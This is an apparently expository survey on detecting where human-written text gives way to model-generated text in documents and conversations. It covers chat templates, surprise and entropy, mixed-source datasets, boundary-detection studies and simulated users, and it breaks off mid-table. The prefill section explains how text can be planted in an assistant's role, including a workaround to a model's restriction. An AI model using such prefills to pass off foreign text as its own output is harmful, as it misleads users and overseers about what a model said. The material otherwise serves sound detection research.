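# Telling human-written from model-generated turns in one conversation, and how the difference enters learned preferences

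## How human and generated turns come to share a conversation

Language models learn to hold conversations partly from records of earlier ones. In many of these records, a person wrote some of the messages and a model wrote the others, or a model took over a conversation that people began. The change of writer can leave traces in the style of the text and in how predictable each word is. Developers also use such records to teach models which responses people prefer, so a model can learn to treat these traces as part of what makes a response good.

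In an invented chat about a dying plant, a person writes the first message as the user, "my basil keeps dying on the windowsill, any ideas". The same person then writes the assistant's reply, "too much water probably. poke the soil, if its damp leave it alone". After that, a language model writes both sides. Its user turn is "That makes sense, thank you! How often should I check the soil?", and its assistant turn recommends every two to three days and adds a tidy list of warning signs. The *handoff point*, where the writer changes, is between the second and third messages.

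Each message is a *turn*. Each turn has a role, either user or assistant, and a *source*, the person or particular model that wrote it. In the basil chat, the role changes at every turn and the source changes once. Role and source are easy to confuse because in everyday chatbot use the user is a person and the assistant is a model. In training data, though, models often write user turns and people often write assistant turns.

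### What the model receives

A language model takes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Programmers add the structure of a conversation, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, describes in its guide *Chat templates*. The programmer supplies a list of messages, each with a role and content, and a *chat template* turns the list into one long sequence of tokens, usually with special markers showing where each role begins and ends. The markers differ between models, even between two tuned from the same base model.

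The list of turns has no field for the source of each turn. A reply that a volunteer typed and a reply that a model generated sit between identical markers, so a model or a detector can only use the text to tell them apart.

This also makes a *prefill* possible, which is text that someone else places in the assistant's turn and that looks like the model's own earlier output. A programmer writes the start of the turn and leaves off the marker that would close it, and the model continues from there. The example from Hugging Face starts the answer with a piece of JSON, a data format, which the model then continues. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended the technique for skipping preambles and for keeping its model Claude in character during role-play. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026),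 a release note from a software vendor, Claude 4.6 and later do not support a prefill at the end of a conversation. Agno's workaround adds a user message after the prefill, so text the model didn't write can still appear in the assistant's role as long as it does not come last.

Text that a model generated itself is *on-policy* for that model, and text from anywhere else is *off-policy*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a system's way of choosing its next action, which here is the next token. A paragraph by Llama, Meta's open model, is on-policy for Llama and off-policy for every other model, and anything a person types is off-policy for all of them. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, use a stricter definition. They took "Haggis is", the first words of a model's answer to a request to describe haggis, and placed them after a different request, to think of a food.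 They count the result as off-policy, even though the model wrote the words.

### Surprise and entropy

Two numbers describe a text using the model's predictions. Suppose the basil reply has reached "too much", and for the next word the model gives "water" a probability of 0.7, "sun" 0.2 and "salt" 0.1.

*Surprise* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, S = −ln p. The surprise is −ln 0.7, about 0.36, if the next word is "water", and −ln 0.1, about 2.30, if it is "salt". With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

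*Entropy* is the average surprise the model expects before the word arrives. Each possible word contributes its surprise, weighted by its own probability:

H = −Σ p ln p = 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.80 nats

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and it is zero when the model is certain. Unlike surprise, it does not depend on which word the writer then chooses.

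In on-policy text the expected surprise equals the entropy, as G. and Lindsey note. If the model repeatedly draws its next word from the probabilities above, its surprise will average 0.80 nats, assuming nobody has sharpened the probabilities before the draw, as developers often do. A person draws from some other distribution. Someone who writes "salt" four times in ten, and "water" and "sun" three times each, would cause an average surprise of 1.51 nats, but a writer who always puts "water" would cause only 0.36. The average surprise of off-policy text can therefore be higher or lower than the entropy, and a single token is never enough to show the difference.

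### Four places where sources meet

A *preference pair* is two responses to the same conversation, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. Developers train a *reward model* on many such pairs to give any response a single score. Training pushes the score of each chosen response above that of the rejected one, usually under the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Developers then use the scores to train the chatbot. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves.

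| Where the sources meet | What both sides of the change share | What the new source writes | Where the change falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model answers a human-written history | The person's turns so far | The next assistant turn | Inside the conversation |
| A simulated user continues a real conversation | A real user's turns and a chatbot's replies | The next user turn | Inside the conversation |
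| Foreign text replaces an assistant turn | The turns around it | One assistant turn, or the start of one | Inside the conversation, often twice: into the foreign text and out again |
| Chosen and rejected responses have different sources | The history that both responses answer | One of two rival responses | Between two whole responses |

In an ordinary chatbot log, a person writes the user turns and a model writes the replies. Each turn's role identifies its writer, so telling them apart is a rather uninteresting detection problem.

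That coincidence no longer holds when a *simulated user*, a language model that writes the user's turns, takes part. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took logged conversations in which the assistant had just challenged or endorsed one of the user's positions, cut them off there, and had language models write the user's next message. The log also contains the real next message, so each conversation has both a human and a generated continuation of the same text.

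The most controlled material on replaced assistant turns comes from Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They picked one assistant turn in each of 198 conversations. In some versions they left that turn unchanged, and in most of the others they replaced it with text from one of six other models. Fourteen models then judged, among other things, whether the turn was original. The conversations come from OASST1, where volunteers wrote nearly all of the assistant turns, and from HH-RLHF, where Anthropic's models wrote them. A replacement may therefore put a model's turn among human ones or one model's turn among another's, and even the unchanged turns are generally off-policy for the model under test. In other experiments, the same group inserted half-finished reasoning, or about the first 25 words of an answer, and broke off mid-sentence, so that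 the handoff point fell inside a turn.

A preference pair can also combine two sources, but each response in it has only one. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several recipes for building pairs. In one, GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the model in training wrote every rejected one, so a learner could get every label right by recognising GPT-4o. In another, the model in training wrote all the candidates and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Most of the evidence on source and reward comes from comparing separate responses in this way, and it does not automatically apply to a conversation that changes source partway through.

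### Who wrote what in four datasets

Four public datasets supply much of the material for this research, and their make-up is easy to get wrong.

OASST1 is the most fully human-written of them. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) describe in *OpenAssistant Conversations* how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns and ranked competing assistant replies. The full set has 161,443 messages, of which 8,576 (about 5%) are synthetic. Volunteers worked one message at a time, so a single conversation can have several human writers. Some volunteers pasted in answers from ChatGPT, which was already popular. The organisers banned those they caught and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model", but concede that some generated text will have slipped through. But their own guidelines told volunteers to remind users, on risky topics, that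 the assistant is a language model, so some of the human text deliberately imitates a machine.

In HH-RLHF, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), humans write the user turns and models generate the assistant turns. A paid crowdworker writes a message and sees two possible replies, nearly always from language models with 52 billion parameters. The replies may come from the same model or from different ones. The worker picks one, and the conversation continues from it. For the helpfulness data, workers picked the better reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* reply, so those conversations continue from that one.

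WildChat is a log of conversations and has no preference labels. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share the transcripts, and released 1,039,785 conversations, about 41% of which go beyond a single exchange. (*WildChat* counts a message and its reply as one turn, so its 2.6 million turns are about 5.3 million in the sense used here.) People sent the user turns but did not write all of them, since many of the prompts meant to get round the chatbot's restrictions are exact copies of texts that circulate online. It is less safe to assume that people sent the user turns in the later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily traffic late in the collection period, and uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of what it calls non-conversational activity. Of the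 1,821 conversations Huang selected from the larger release, 233 date from 2025. That is a modest share, and selecting for explicit disagreement or endorsement probably screened out much of this activity, but it is still an assumption that a "real user" from that period is a person.

Hardly any of the responses in *UltraFeedback* are human-written, and none of the scores are. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions from six existing datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 then scored the responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and because it was also in the pool, it sometimes scored its own responses. Of the four teams, this one took the most deliberate precaution against confusing a response's source with its quality. It included models of several sizes from the same family, so that a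 family's style would appear in both good and bad responses.

### "Human-chosen" is not "human-written"

In HH-RLHF, a model wrote both responses and a person chose between them. In OASST1, people wrote the responses too. The phrase "human preference data" covers both datasets, and readers who confuse them will misread many results. For example, one recipe in *More is Less* pairs "human-chosen" responses from existing datasets with responses by the model in training. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude from the comparison that models learn safety better from their own outputs than from those of stronger models or humans. But the safety dataset in their main experiments consists of responses by Alpaca models. They apply the same recipe to UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did the scoring, so the "human-chosen" responses there may not even have been chosen by humans. Their experiments therefore provide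 some evidence about other models' text but very little about human writing.

There are early hints that the distinction matters for rewards. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models, trained only on generated responses, strongly preferred the worse answer in one pair written entirely by people. They suggest the unfamiliar source as a possible reason. Kilcher and colleagues had the opposite mismatch. They trained reward models on human-written replies and used them to score a model's output. Their gains were less consistent than those OpenAI had reported with rankings of model output, and they also suspect the data. Neither team tested its explanation, and a subtly misleading answer might fool a reward model regardless of who wrote it.

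That leaves two separate questions. Can a detector, or a language model itself, tell from the text alone where the source changes? And does the source of a response affect what a model learns to prefer?

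## Finding the point where generated text begins

Most detectors of generated text assign one label to a whole passage. If a person wrote the opening and a model wrote the rest, either label is wrong for part of the passage. *Boundary detection* tries to find the point where the writer changes. It needs a score for each small piece of the text and a rule for deciding where the scores change.

The simplest version uses surprisal, which is higher for tokens to which a language model assigns lower probability. A program computes the surprisal of every token and averages the values within each sentence. Generated text usually has lower surprisal than human text, so the averages should drop where generation begins. The program tries every possible cut between sentences and keeps the one that best divides the series of averages.

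Take an invented text of eight sentences with average surprises of 3.1, 2.8, 3.3, 2.9, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8 and 2.0 nats. For a cut after sentence k of n, the split score is

k(n − k)/n × (mean of the first k − mean of the rest)²

| Cut after sentence | Mean before | Mean after | Split score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.10 | 2.40 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 2.33 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3.07 | 2.14 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 3.03 | 1.95 | 2.31 |
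| 5 | 2.80 | 1.97 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 2.68 | 1.90 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 2.56 | 2.00 | 0.27 |

The score peaks at k = 4, so the program places the boundary after sentence 4.

The factor k(n − k)/n is needed because a mean over one or two sentences is noisy, so without it a single odd sentence near either end could determine where the cut goes. Suppose sentence 8 were a stock closing line with a surprise of only 0.5. The squared difference alone would be largest for a cut just before that line, at about 4.2, compared with 2.1 for the cut after sentence 4. With the factor, the score before sentence 8 falls to 3.7 and the score after sentence 4 rises to 4.2, so the cut stays after sentence 4.

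This rule always returns some cut, even for a text by a single writer, so a detector needs a threshold below which it reports no boundary. The rule also ignores the direction of the change, so deciding which side the model wrote takes a separate step.

### Human readers

Some of the earliest evidence on this task comes from Real or Fake Text (RoFT), a game in which a player reads a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. A person wrote the opening, and after each new sentence the player decides whether a machine has taken over. The player scores five points for choosing the first generated sentence, one point less for each sentence of delay, and nothing for guessing too early.

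In a pilot for *RoFT*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to read news articles continued by GROVER, a model built to write news, and guess where the continuation began. About a quarter of the workers failed an attention check. Among the 1,848 guesses from the rest, 15.8% identified the exact boundary, and the average guess was about two sentences late.

The main study in *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) used students on an artificial intelligence course and a wider range of texts: news, stories, recipes and presidential speeches. Of 21,646 usable guesses, 23.4% were exactly right, compared with 10% expected by chance. When a passage contained generated sentences, students chose one of them 72.3% of the time, so they could often recognise generated text, but usually only after reading some of it. Students who received a guide to typical errors,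 and extra credit that depended on their score, improved with practice, while the other group did not.

The point where generated text begins was easiest to find in recipes. If a step uses cream that isn't in the ingredients list, a model probably wrote that step.

These figures probably understate what an attentive reader could have done at the time. In some rounds the passage simply jumped to an unrelated news article, and players still averaged only 2.75 points out of 5. But most of the generated text came from versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and the larger version was harder to spot than the smaller one. Dugan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which readers judging whole passages did no better than chance at identifying text from GPT-3. The RoFT results are therefore best read as a record of how well people detected text from older models.

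### Trained detectors

In *AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT*, Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues (2023) gave the same passages to automatic detectors. The best detector, a fine-tuned version of the small language model RoBERTa, found the exact boundary 49.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the human players. The comparison somewhat favours RoBERTa, which saw all ten sentences at once. The team also had GPT-3.5 continue the same human openings, and RoBERTa reached 54.6% on those texts.

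They also tried a method close to the worked example. They used a language model to measure the average surprise in each sentence and how much it varied, then trained a simple classifier to place the boundary from those numbers. With Phi-1.5 as the measuring model, the classifier was right 29.7% of the time on the original RoFT texts and 50.8% on the GPT-3.5 texts. With the much larger LLaMA-2-7B, those figures were only 22.3% and 41.5%. Kushnareva and colleagues suggest that Phi-1.5 did well because its training data included text by GPT-3.5. If so, a measuring model's similarity to the source of the generated text matters more than its size.

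GPT-4 did poorly when asked to find the boundary. It was right on 9.1% of the GPT-3.5 texts, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 13.8%. A classifier that used only the length of each sentence reached 25.7%.

*SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition task to find the exact word where generated text begins. The texts were student essays and reviews of academic papers. A person wrote up to half of each text, and a GPT or LLaMA-2 model wrote the rest. The measure was the *mean absolute error*, the average number of words between the predicted boundary and the true one. Teams could train only on reviews continued by ChatGPT, but the test also included the essays and text from several other generators.

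Of 30 systems, 11 beat the organisers' baseline error of 21.54 words. The best reached 15.68 and the worst 87.72. After the competition, Voznyuk and Konovalov (2024), in *DeepPavlov at SemEval-2024 Task 8*, reduced their error from 19.25 in the official entry to 13.38. Their main technique was to extract shorter passages from the training texts, each still containing the boundary. This made the boundary positions more varied, so the detector could rely less on where boundaries usually fall.

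The average error was 13 words, about a sentence, but the errors were very uneven. Voznyuk and Konovalov found 276 test texts on which their best model missed by more than 100 tokens. Only 75 of these were reviews, the kind of text in its training data. Based on the test set's published make-up, the model missed by that much on about 1% of the reviews and 5% of the essays.

### New generators and new subjects

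The same organisers measured the effect of unfamiliar sources more directly. Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024), in *M4GT-Bench*, trained a detector based on DeBERTa-v3, another small language model, on reviews continued by ChatGPT, by LLaMA-2-7B, or by both. The mean absolute errors, in words, were:

| Generator of the training reviews | Tested on LLaMA-2-7B reviews | Tested on ChatGPT reviews | Full test set, with essays and more generators |
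|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.57 | 2.63 | 15.55 |
| ChatGPT only | 14.96 | 2.53 | 19.67 |
| LLaMA-2-7B only | 0.66 | 24.59 | 32.35 |

When the detector had been trained on the same generator and kind of text, it was off by less than three words. Changing only the generator raised the error to 15 to 25 words.

An error of half a word is suspiciously low, and may be partly due to artifacts in the data. Voznyuk and Konovalov noticed that some generated parts of the competition texts began with three double quotation marks, and that others repeated the human opening or looped. A detector can learn these artifacts without learning much about how models write, and it will then fail when a new generator, or just a new prompt, produces different ones.

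Kushnareva and colleagues saw similar drops on RoFT. They trained RoBERTa on the output of all generators but one and tested it on the one left out. For OpenAI's davinci model, accuracy fell from 63.3% on familiar generators to 19.7%. For the small GPT-2 it fell from 46.0% to 8.8%, although human readers found GPT-2's mistakes among the easiest to spot. The suggested explanation is that RoBERTa had learned to treat irregular writing as a sign of a human. Boundaries also fell in different places in the GPT-2 texts, which may explain some of the drop.

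Classifiers can also make mistakes on subjects missing from their training data. RoBERTa tended to label recipes as fully generated when it hadn't been trained on any, perhaps because both recipes and ChatGPT's answers are full of lists. It also often put the boundary in the middle of a human-written story. Human stories tend to have two or three peaks of surprise, for example at a plot twist, and the fall after a peak can look like the start of generated text. The better surprise-based classifiers could handle the peaks because they also measured how much surprise varied within each sentence, and they did well on stories even when they hadn't been trained on any.

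### Boundary detection as a change-point problem

Statisticians have long studied *change-point detection*, the problem of finding where the average of a noisy series shifts. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply it in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* to texts with any number of boundaries between human and model writing.

Their method starts from an existing detector's score for each sentence. They explain it using Fast-DetectGPT, which takes the log-probability of each actual token, subtracts the expected log-probability at that position, and averages the differences. If the same model supplies both the log-probabilities and the distribution used for the expectation, each difference is entropy minus surprise. A list of unusual names has high surprise whoever writes it, but its entropy is high too, so the subtraction partly corrects for difficult content.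 Generated text tends to score higher than human text. The main experiments use AdaDetectGPT, a trained refinement of this score.

For a stretch of text cut into a left part with n₁ sentences and a right part with n₂, the method computes the *CUSUM* statistic:

C = √(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)) × |mean score on the left − mean score on the right|

Its square is the split score from the worked example. The team's main improvement is to weight each sentence, because a four-word sentence gives a much less reliable score than a forty-word one. The ideal weight is one divided by the variance of the sentence's score. In practice, the weight can be based on an estimate of that variance or be a power of the sentence's length. The counts n₁ and n₂ then become total weights, and the means become weighted means.

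A text with several boundaries needs more than one cut. If a passage goes from human to model and back to human, any single cut leaves human sentences on both sides, which weakens the contrast. The method therefore draws 200 random stretches of the text and finds the best cut in each. It discards every stretch whose best C is below a threshold and keeps the shortest of the rest, which is the least likely to contain two boundaries. It records that stretch's cut, divides the text there, and repeats the search on each side until no stretch reaches the threshold.

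The threshold in the experiments is √(ln N) for a text of N sentences, or about 1.44 for eight sentences. If surprise replaced the detector's score in the worked example, the cut after sentence 4 would have C = √2.31 ≈ 1.52, just above the threshold. No cut in any stretch within either half would have C above 0.36, so the search would end with one boundary.

The method scores each segment as a whole, sorts the segments into two groups, and labels the group with the higher average score as generated. If it has found no boundary, it runs an ordinary detector on the whole text.

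#### What the theory guarantees

Write μ_m and μ_h for the expected scores of a model's sentence and a human's sentence, and Δ for the total weight of the shortest segment. The guarantee for the weighted method applies when

(μ_m − μ_h)² × Δ ≥ c × log(N/δ)

where c is a constant and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The method then finds the right number of boundaries with high probability. The total weight of the text between each true boundary and its estimate is at most of the order of log(N/δ)/(μ_m − μ_h)².

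If the variance of a sentence's score is inversely proportional to its length, these weights amount to token counts. The theorem then gives the number of tokens each segment needs and a bound, also in tokens, on the estimate's error. Halving the gap between human and model scores quadruples both numbers. The bound for the unweighted method depends on the noisiest sentence in the text, so one very short sentence loosens the bound for the whole text.

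Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure using the same scores can do better in the worst case, except by a constant factor. A better detector could still help by widening the gap between μ_m and μ_h.

The constants are unspecified, so the theorem can't be used to calculate the error, measured in words, for a particular text. The basic version also assumes that sentence scores are independent and their variances known. A further theorem relaxes both assumptions but gives a larger bound. It still assumes that all human sentences share one expected score and all generated sentences share another. A human story with a plot twist may well break this assumption, and a change-point method could then report a boundary where only the plot has changed.

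#### Results

For the main test, the team took 100 human documents from each of three datasets and had GPT-5-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 write part of each one, with a single boundary at a random place. They measured error with *WindowDiff*, which slides a window along the text and, at each position, compares the number of boundaries the method placed inside the window with the true number. A score of zero is perfect, and a method that places many extra boundaries can score above 1.

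| Method | WikiQA | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted change-point method | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Unweighted change-point method | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Majority vote among neighbouring sentences | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Each sentence judged separately | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Asking the model that wrote the generated part | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| TextTiling, which divides text by topic | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

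Judging sentences one at a time works badly on news and stories because every wrong label creates extra boundaries, about seven per news text and twelve per story.

In the TextTiling row, the boundary count is off by exactly one in every dataset, which means that the method found no boundaries at all. An error of about 0.3 is therefore the baseline for a method that finds nothing. Compared with that baseline, the change-point method does well on news and fairly well on WikiQA, but it is barely better on stories, where it also reported an average of 2.6 boundaries too many per story. In a separate check on stories continued by GPT-5-mini, raising the threshold until the method found almost no boundaries lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.29.

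The weighted method remained reasonably accurate with several boundaries. The team divided stories into equal segments that alternated between human and generated text, with one to eight boundaries per story. The error rose from 0.26 to 0.33 for Claude's text and from 0.39 to 0.43 for GPT-5-mini's. At eight boundaries, the method missed on average fewer than one boundary with Claude and about two with GPT-5-mini.

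### Paraphrase, editing and short text

All of these tests use unedited human text on one side of the boundary and unedited generated text on the other. Li and colleagues also ran two tests with edited text. In one, they swapped a pair of neighbouring words in every generated sentence. In the other, they had a language model paraphrase the human sentences. The weighted method's error was between 0.35 and 0.42, and it was the lowest of the five methods in five of the six comparisons.

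The paraphrase test is odd because it is unclear that a human sentence should still be labelled "human" once a model has reworded it. The experiment also does not cover paraphrasing the generated part, which someone trying to hide generated text would be more likely to do. The SemEval organisers count paraphrase and back-translation (translating a text into another language and back) among the known weaknesses of current detectors.

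CoAuthor is the most realistic material for studying human editing. It records 1,445 sessions in which 63 people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3. The writers could accept a suggestion and then change it, so some sentences have two sources. Li and colleagues therefore sorted sentences into three classes: human, generated and collaborative. Both versions of their method missed about 2.7 boundaries per text and had an error of 0.36, slightly better than the 0.39 of a system trained on the same dataset. These results show that edited text is difficult, but they don't show how much editing it takes to hide a boundary. In the extreme case, a person adds a single word to a generated sentence, and Wang, Mansurov and colleagues expect a detector without access to the generator to have great difficulty finding that word.

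Short text is the most basic obstacle. Li and colleagues ran four detectors on passages of different lengths, and accuracy generally rose with length. When they looked for boundaries token by token, the error was 0.22 if the model had written 100 tokens and 0.38 if it had written 40. Many chat messages are even shorter, such as the opening message about the dying basil, which has ten words.

### From documents to conversations

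Turn boundaries in a conversation are already marked, so if the source changes only between turns, the detector can label each turn as human or generated instead of searching for the exact word where the change occurs. A prefill that breaks off mid-sentence is an exception and requires a search within the turn. Labeling whole turns may leave very little text to base each label on.

Roles also make the boundary harder to find in a chat. Users tend to write short, loose messages and assistants longer, tidier ones, whether a person or a model is writing. The style therefore changes at every turn, which makes a change in style weaker evidence of a change of source than it was in the original RoFT-style task.

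Suppose a simulated user takes over halfway through an eight-turn chat. The person's two turns have average surprise of 3.6 and 3.4, and the two generated user turns have 2.6 and 2.5. The assistant's turns stay near 2. In conversation order, the series is 3.6, 2.1, 3.4, 2.0, 2.6, 2.1, 2.5, 1.9. The split score is highest after the first turn, at 1.32, and is only 0.50 at the handoff after turn 4. If the detector uses only the user turns, the score peaks at the handoff, where it is 0.90.

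Keeping a separate series for each role therefore makes sense, but it halves the evidence in each. With only four user turns, even the correct cut would fall below Li and colleagues' threshold if surprise were again used in place of their score. A single replaced assistant turn is even harder to detect, because it forms a segment only one turn long and the guarantee requires enough text in every segment. The turn would have to be long, or very unlike its neighbours, to be detected.

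Few researchers seem to have tested detectors turn by turn on conversations. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) describes one such detector, meant to tell whether a chatbot is writing the user's side. It scores each user turn as it arrives, scores the dialogue so far, and keeps the other party's turns separate, an approach the example above supports. *SPADE* (2025) presents 14 new dialogue datasets to address the shortage of suitable data, and reports that detection becomes more accurate as the chat history grows. That fits the results on short text and means that a detector is weakest just after a handoff, when it has seen only one or two turns from the new source.

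According to Dugan and colleagues, Deriu and colleagues evaluated dialogue systems by having people guess whether turns in a conversation were generated. In *BotChat* (2023), a language model reads a conversation and is asked to identify the first AI-written message by number. Its instructions list several signs of AI writing, including sentences too long for a conversation between people. That sign may work when a model imitates casual chat, but a long sentence in an assistant's turn is weak evidence that a model wrote it.

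The closest parallel to a handoff between turns may come from social media. Wang, Mansurov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kumarage and colleagues, who used features of writing style to detect whether, and when, an AI had started writing an account's tweets. Like one side of a conversation, a timeline is a series of short, clearly separated texts, supposedly by a single writer. But it lacks the other side, which can help with detection because a person and a simulated user may react differently to the same answer. Classifiers trained to tell simulated users from real ones can use those reactions. Other experiments ask a language model which turns someone has replaced.

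## How simulated user turns differ from real ones

A simulated user can differ from a person in wording, in behaviour, and in reaction to what the assistant has just said. The generated user turn in the basil chat differs in wording because it opens with thanks and has perfect punctuation. If it had also volunteered the size of the pot and the watering schedule, that would be a difference in behaviour. If the user had blamed the cold and the assistant had blamed the watering, the user could have reacted by accepting the correction or arguing with it. A simulator can get any one of the three right and the others wrong.

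Most of the evidence comes from conversations in which either a person or a model wrote all the user turns. It shows what differences could appear when the writer changes partway through, but not how noticeable they would be after one or two turns. The exception is Huang's experiment with WildChat, in which simulators continue conversations that real users began.

### Wording

In τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, a language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer instead. The people and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 airline and retail tasks with the same agent.

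Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of the human ones. GPT-4o used "please", "thanks", "sorry" or a similar word in 49.0% of its turns, and people in 15.3% of theirs. When the agent in one task asked for a name and ZIP code, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o replied in full sentences, starting with "Sure!". Punctuation can differ even more. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used a long dash in 59% of its turns, and people in 1.7%.

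Newer models do not necessarily behave more like real users. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat and a similar log, covering 16 subjects from nutrition to job applications. They had a model summarise what each user was trying to do, then had seven simulators attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. Their framework compares the two sets of conversations on eight dimensions: length, language, errors, emotion, personal details, knowledge, aims and feedback. It compares distributions because a trait such as cheerfulness can be unremarkable in one user but unrealistic if a thousand users all share it.

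Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. With a prompt that only described a human user, GPT-4o-mini wrote 418 words and the newer GPT-5.2 wrote 659. The models wrote even more when given a persona suited to the task, and GPT-5.2 reached 2,102 words.

UserLM, a model trained on the messages of WildChat users, wrote less than real users (90 words per conversation) and had a less varied vocabulary, while the prompted models wrote more and had a more varied one. UserLM wrote less partly because Liu and colleagues followed its developers' advice and rejected any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25. It came closest to real users on most measures, but it had an advantage because some of the real conversations came from the log it was trained on.

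Clean grammar does not always distinguish simulated users from real ones. A grammar checker found errors in Gemma 3's messages at about a fifth of the rate for real users, but GPT-5.2 with the simple prompt had a slightly higher error rate than real users.

The widest gaps in wording come from planning tasks. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,124 conversations from 146 people with 1,856 from GPT-based simulated users, all about travel, recipes, gifts or learning a skill. People wrote 37 tokens per turn, and the simulated users wrote 178. A GPT-4o judge labelled the user as polite in 4.7% of the human conversations and 99.8% of the simulated ones. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated users always talked to a GPT model, while the people talked to models from several companies. But the choice of assistant made no significant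 difference to politeness in the human conversations, and it is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Behaviour

People tend to give information a little at a time. In the ZIP code task, the person took eight turns to finish, and GPT-4o took three. Simulators often supply names, order numbers and email addresses before the agent asks for them. UserLM's turns in τ-bench averaged 4.8 such identifiers, compared with 2.6 in human turns.

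Simulated users can hedge more or less than people do. GPT-4o used phrases such as "maybe" or "I think" in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM hedged in 3.0% of its turns, but used markers of certainty such as "definitely" in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people.

GPT-4o also changed its approach more often, in 19.1% of turns compared with 8.4% for people. In one airline task the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested adding bags to a different booking. However, Zhou and colleagues chose that example to illustrate the pattern. Their measure counts phrases such as "instead" and "let's try" in all user turns, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-4o changed its approach because the agent had made a mistake.

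These habits affect how often the agent succeeds. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers, but up to 77.8% with simulated ones. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people, but less often with the four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to those models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

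Telling a simulator to act more like a person may weaken one sign of model authorship while strengthening another. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. Its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11% on those tasks. But hedging rose from 7% to 13%, more than twice the human rate of 6%, and the dashes became even more common.

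Simulated users may also make different requests of the assistant. Liu and colleagues found that in the real conversations about job applications, users mostly asked the chatbot to write or revise something. When GPT-4o-mini simulated the same users, its messages tended to be questions about how to improve a résumé. Each message might look natural, so the difference only becomes clear in the pattern of requests.

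Perfect recall is another suspected sign of a simulated user, because a model can see the whole conversation, while a person may forget what was said ten minutes ago. This idea has little measurement behind it. In the closest evidence, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate, on a five-point scale, how much a user's questions depend on earlier parts of the conversation. About 45% of human conversations received one of the top two ratings, compared with 16% of simulated ones. People seem to refer back more often than simulated users, although this doesn't show how accurately they remember.

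### A classifier trained to recognise simulators

Individual habits are unreliable clues, but a classifier can combine many of them. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) built one from conversations about shopping for clothes. The researchers paid 897 people to shop with a chatbot that recommends products, and collected 4,146 conversations. They sent about 80% of the tasks to a helpful recommender and the rest to a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords and gave irrelevant details.

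The team then built three simulated shoppers based on Google's Gemini models. One worked from a prompt alone. Another also received the three most similar human conversations as examples before each turn. The third was *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on real shoppers' messages.

The classifier, or *discriminator*, was a small Gemini model. It read a whole conversation and estimated the probability that a human shopper took part. Before training, with only a prompt listing typical signs of human and simulated users, it was right 57% of the time. After training on human conversations and conversations from all three simulators, it was right 99% of the time on conversations held back for testing. Its average estimate for the simulated conversations was 0.004.

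Much of that success probably came from wording, since a simpler classifier that used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words reached 92%. It worked on all three simulators together, even though they had different training and prompts.

The discriminator's success depended heavily on having seen the right simulators. In a separate test, Meshi and colleagues trained it on one simulator and tried it on another:

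| Simulator in the training data | Simulator in the test data | Accuracy | Simulated conversations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Prompted | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted | Fine-tuned | 48% | 4% |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned | Prompted | 98% | 96% |

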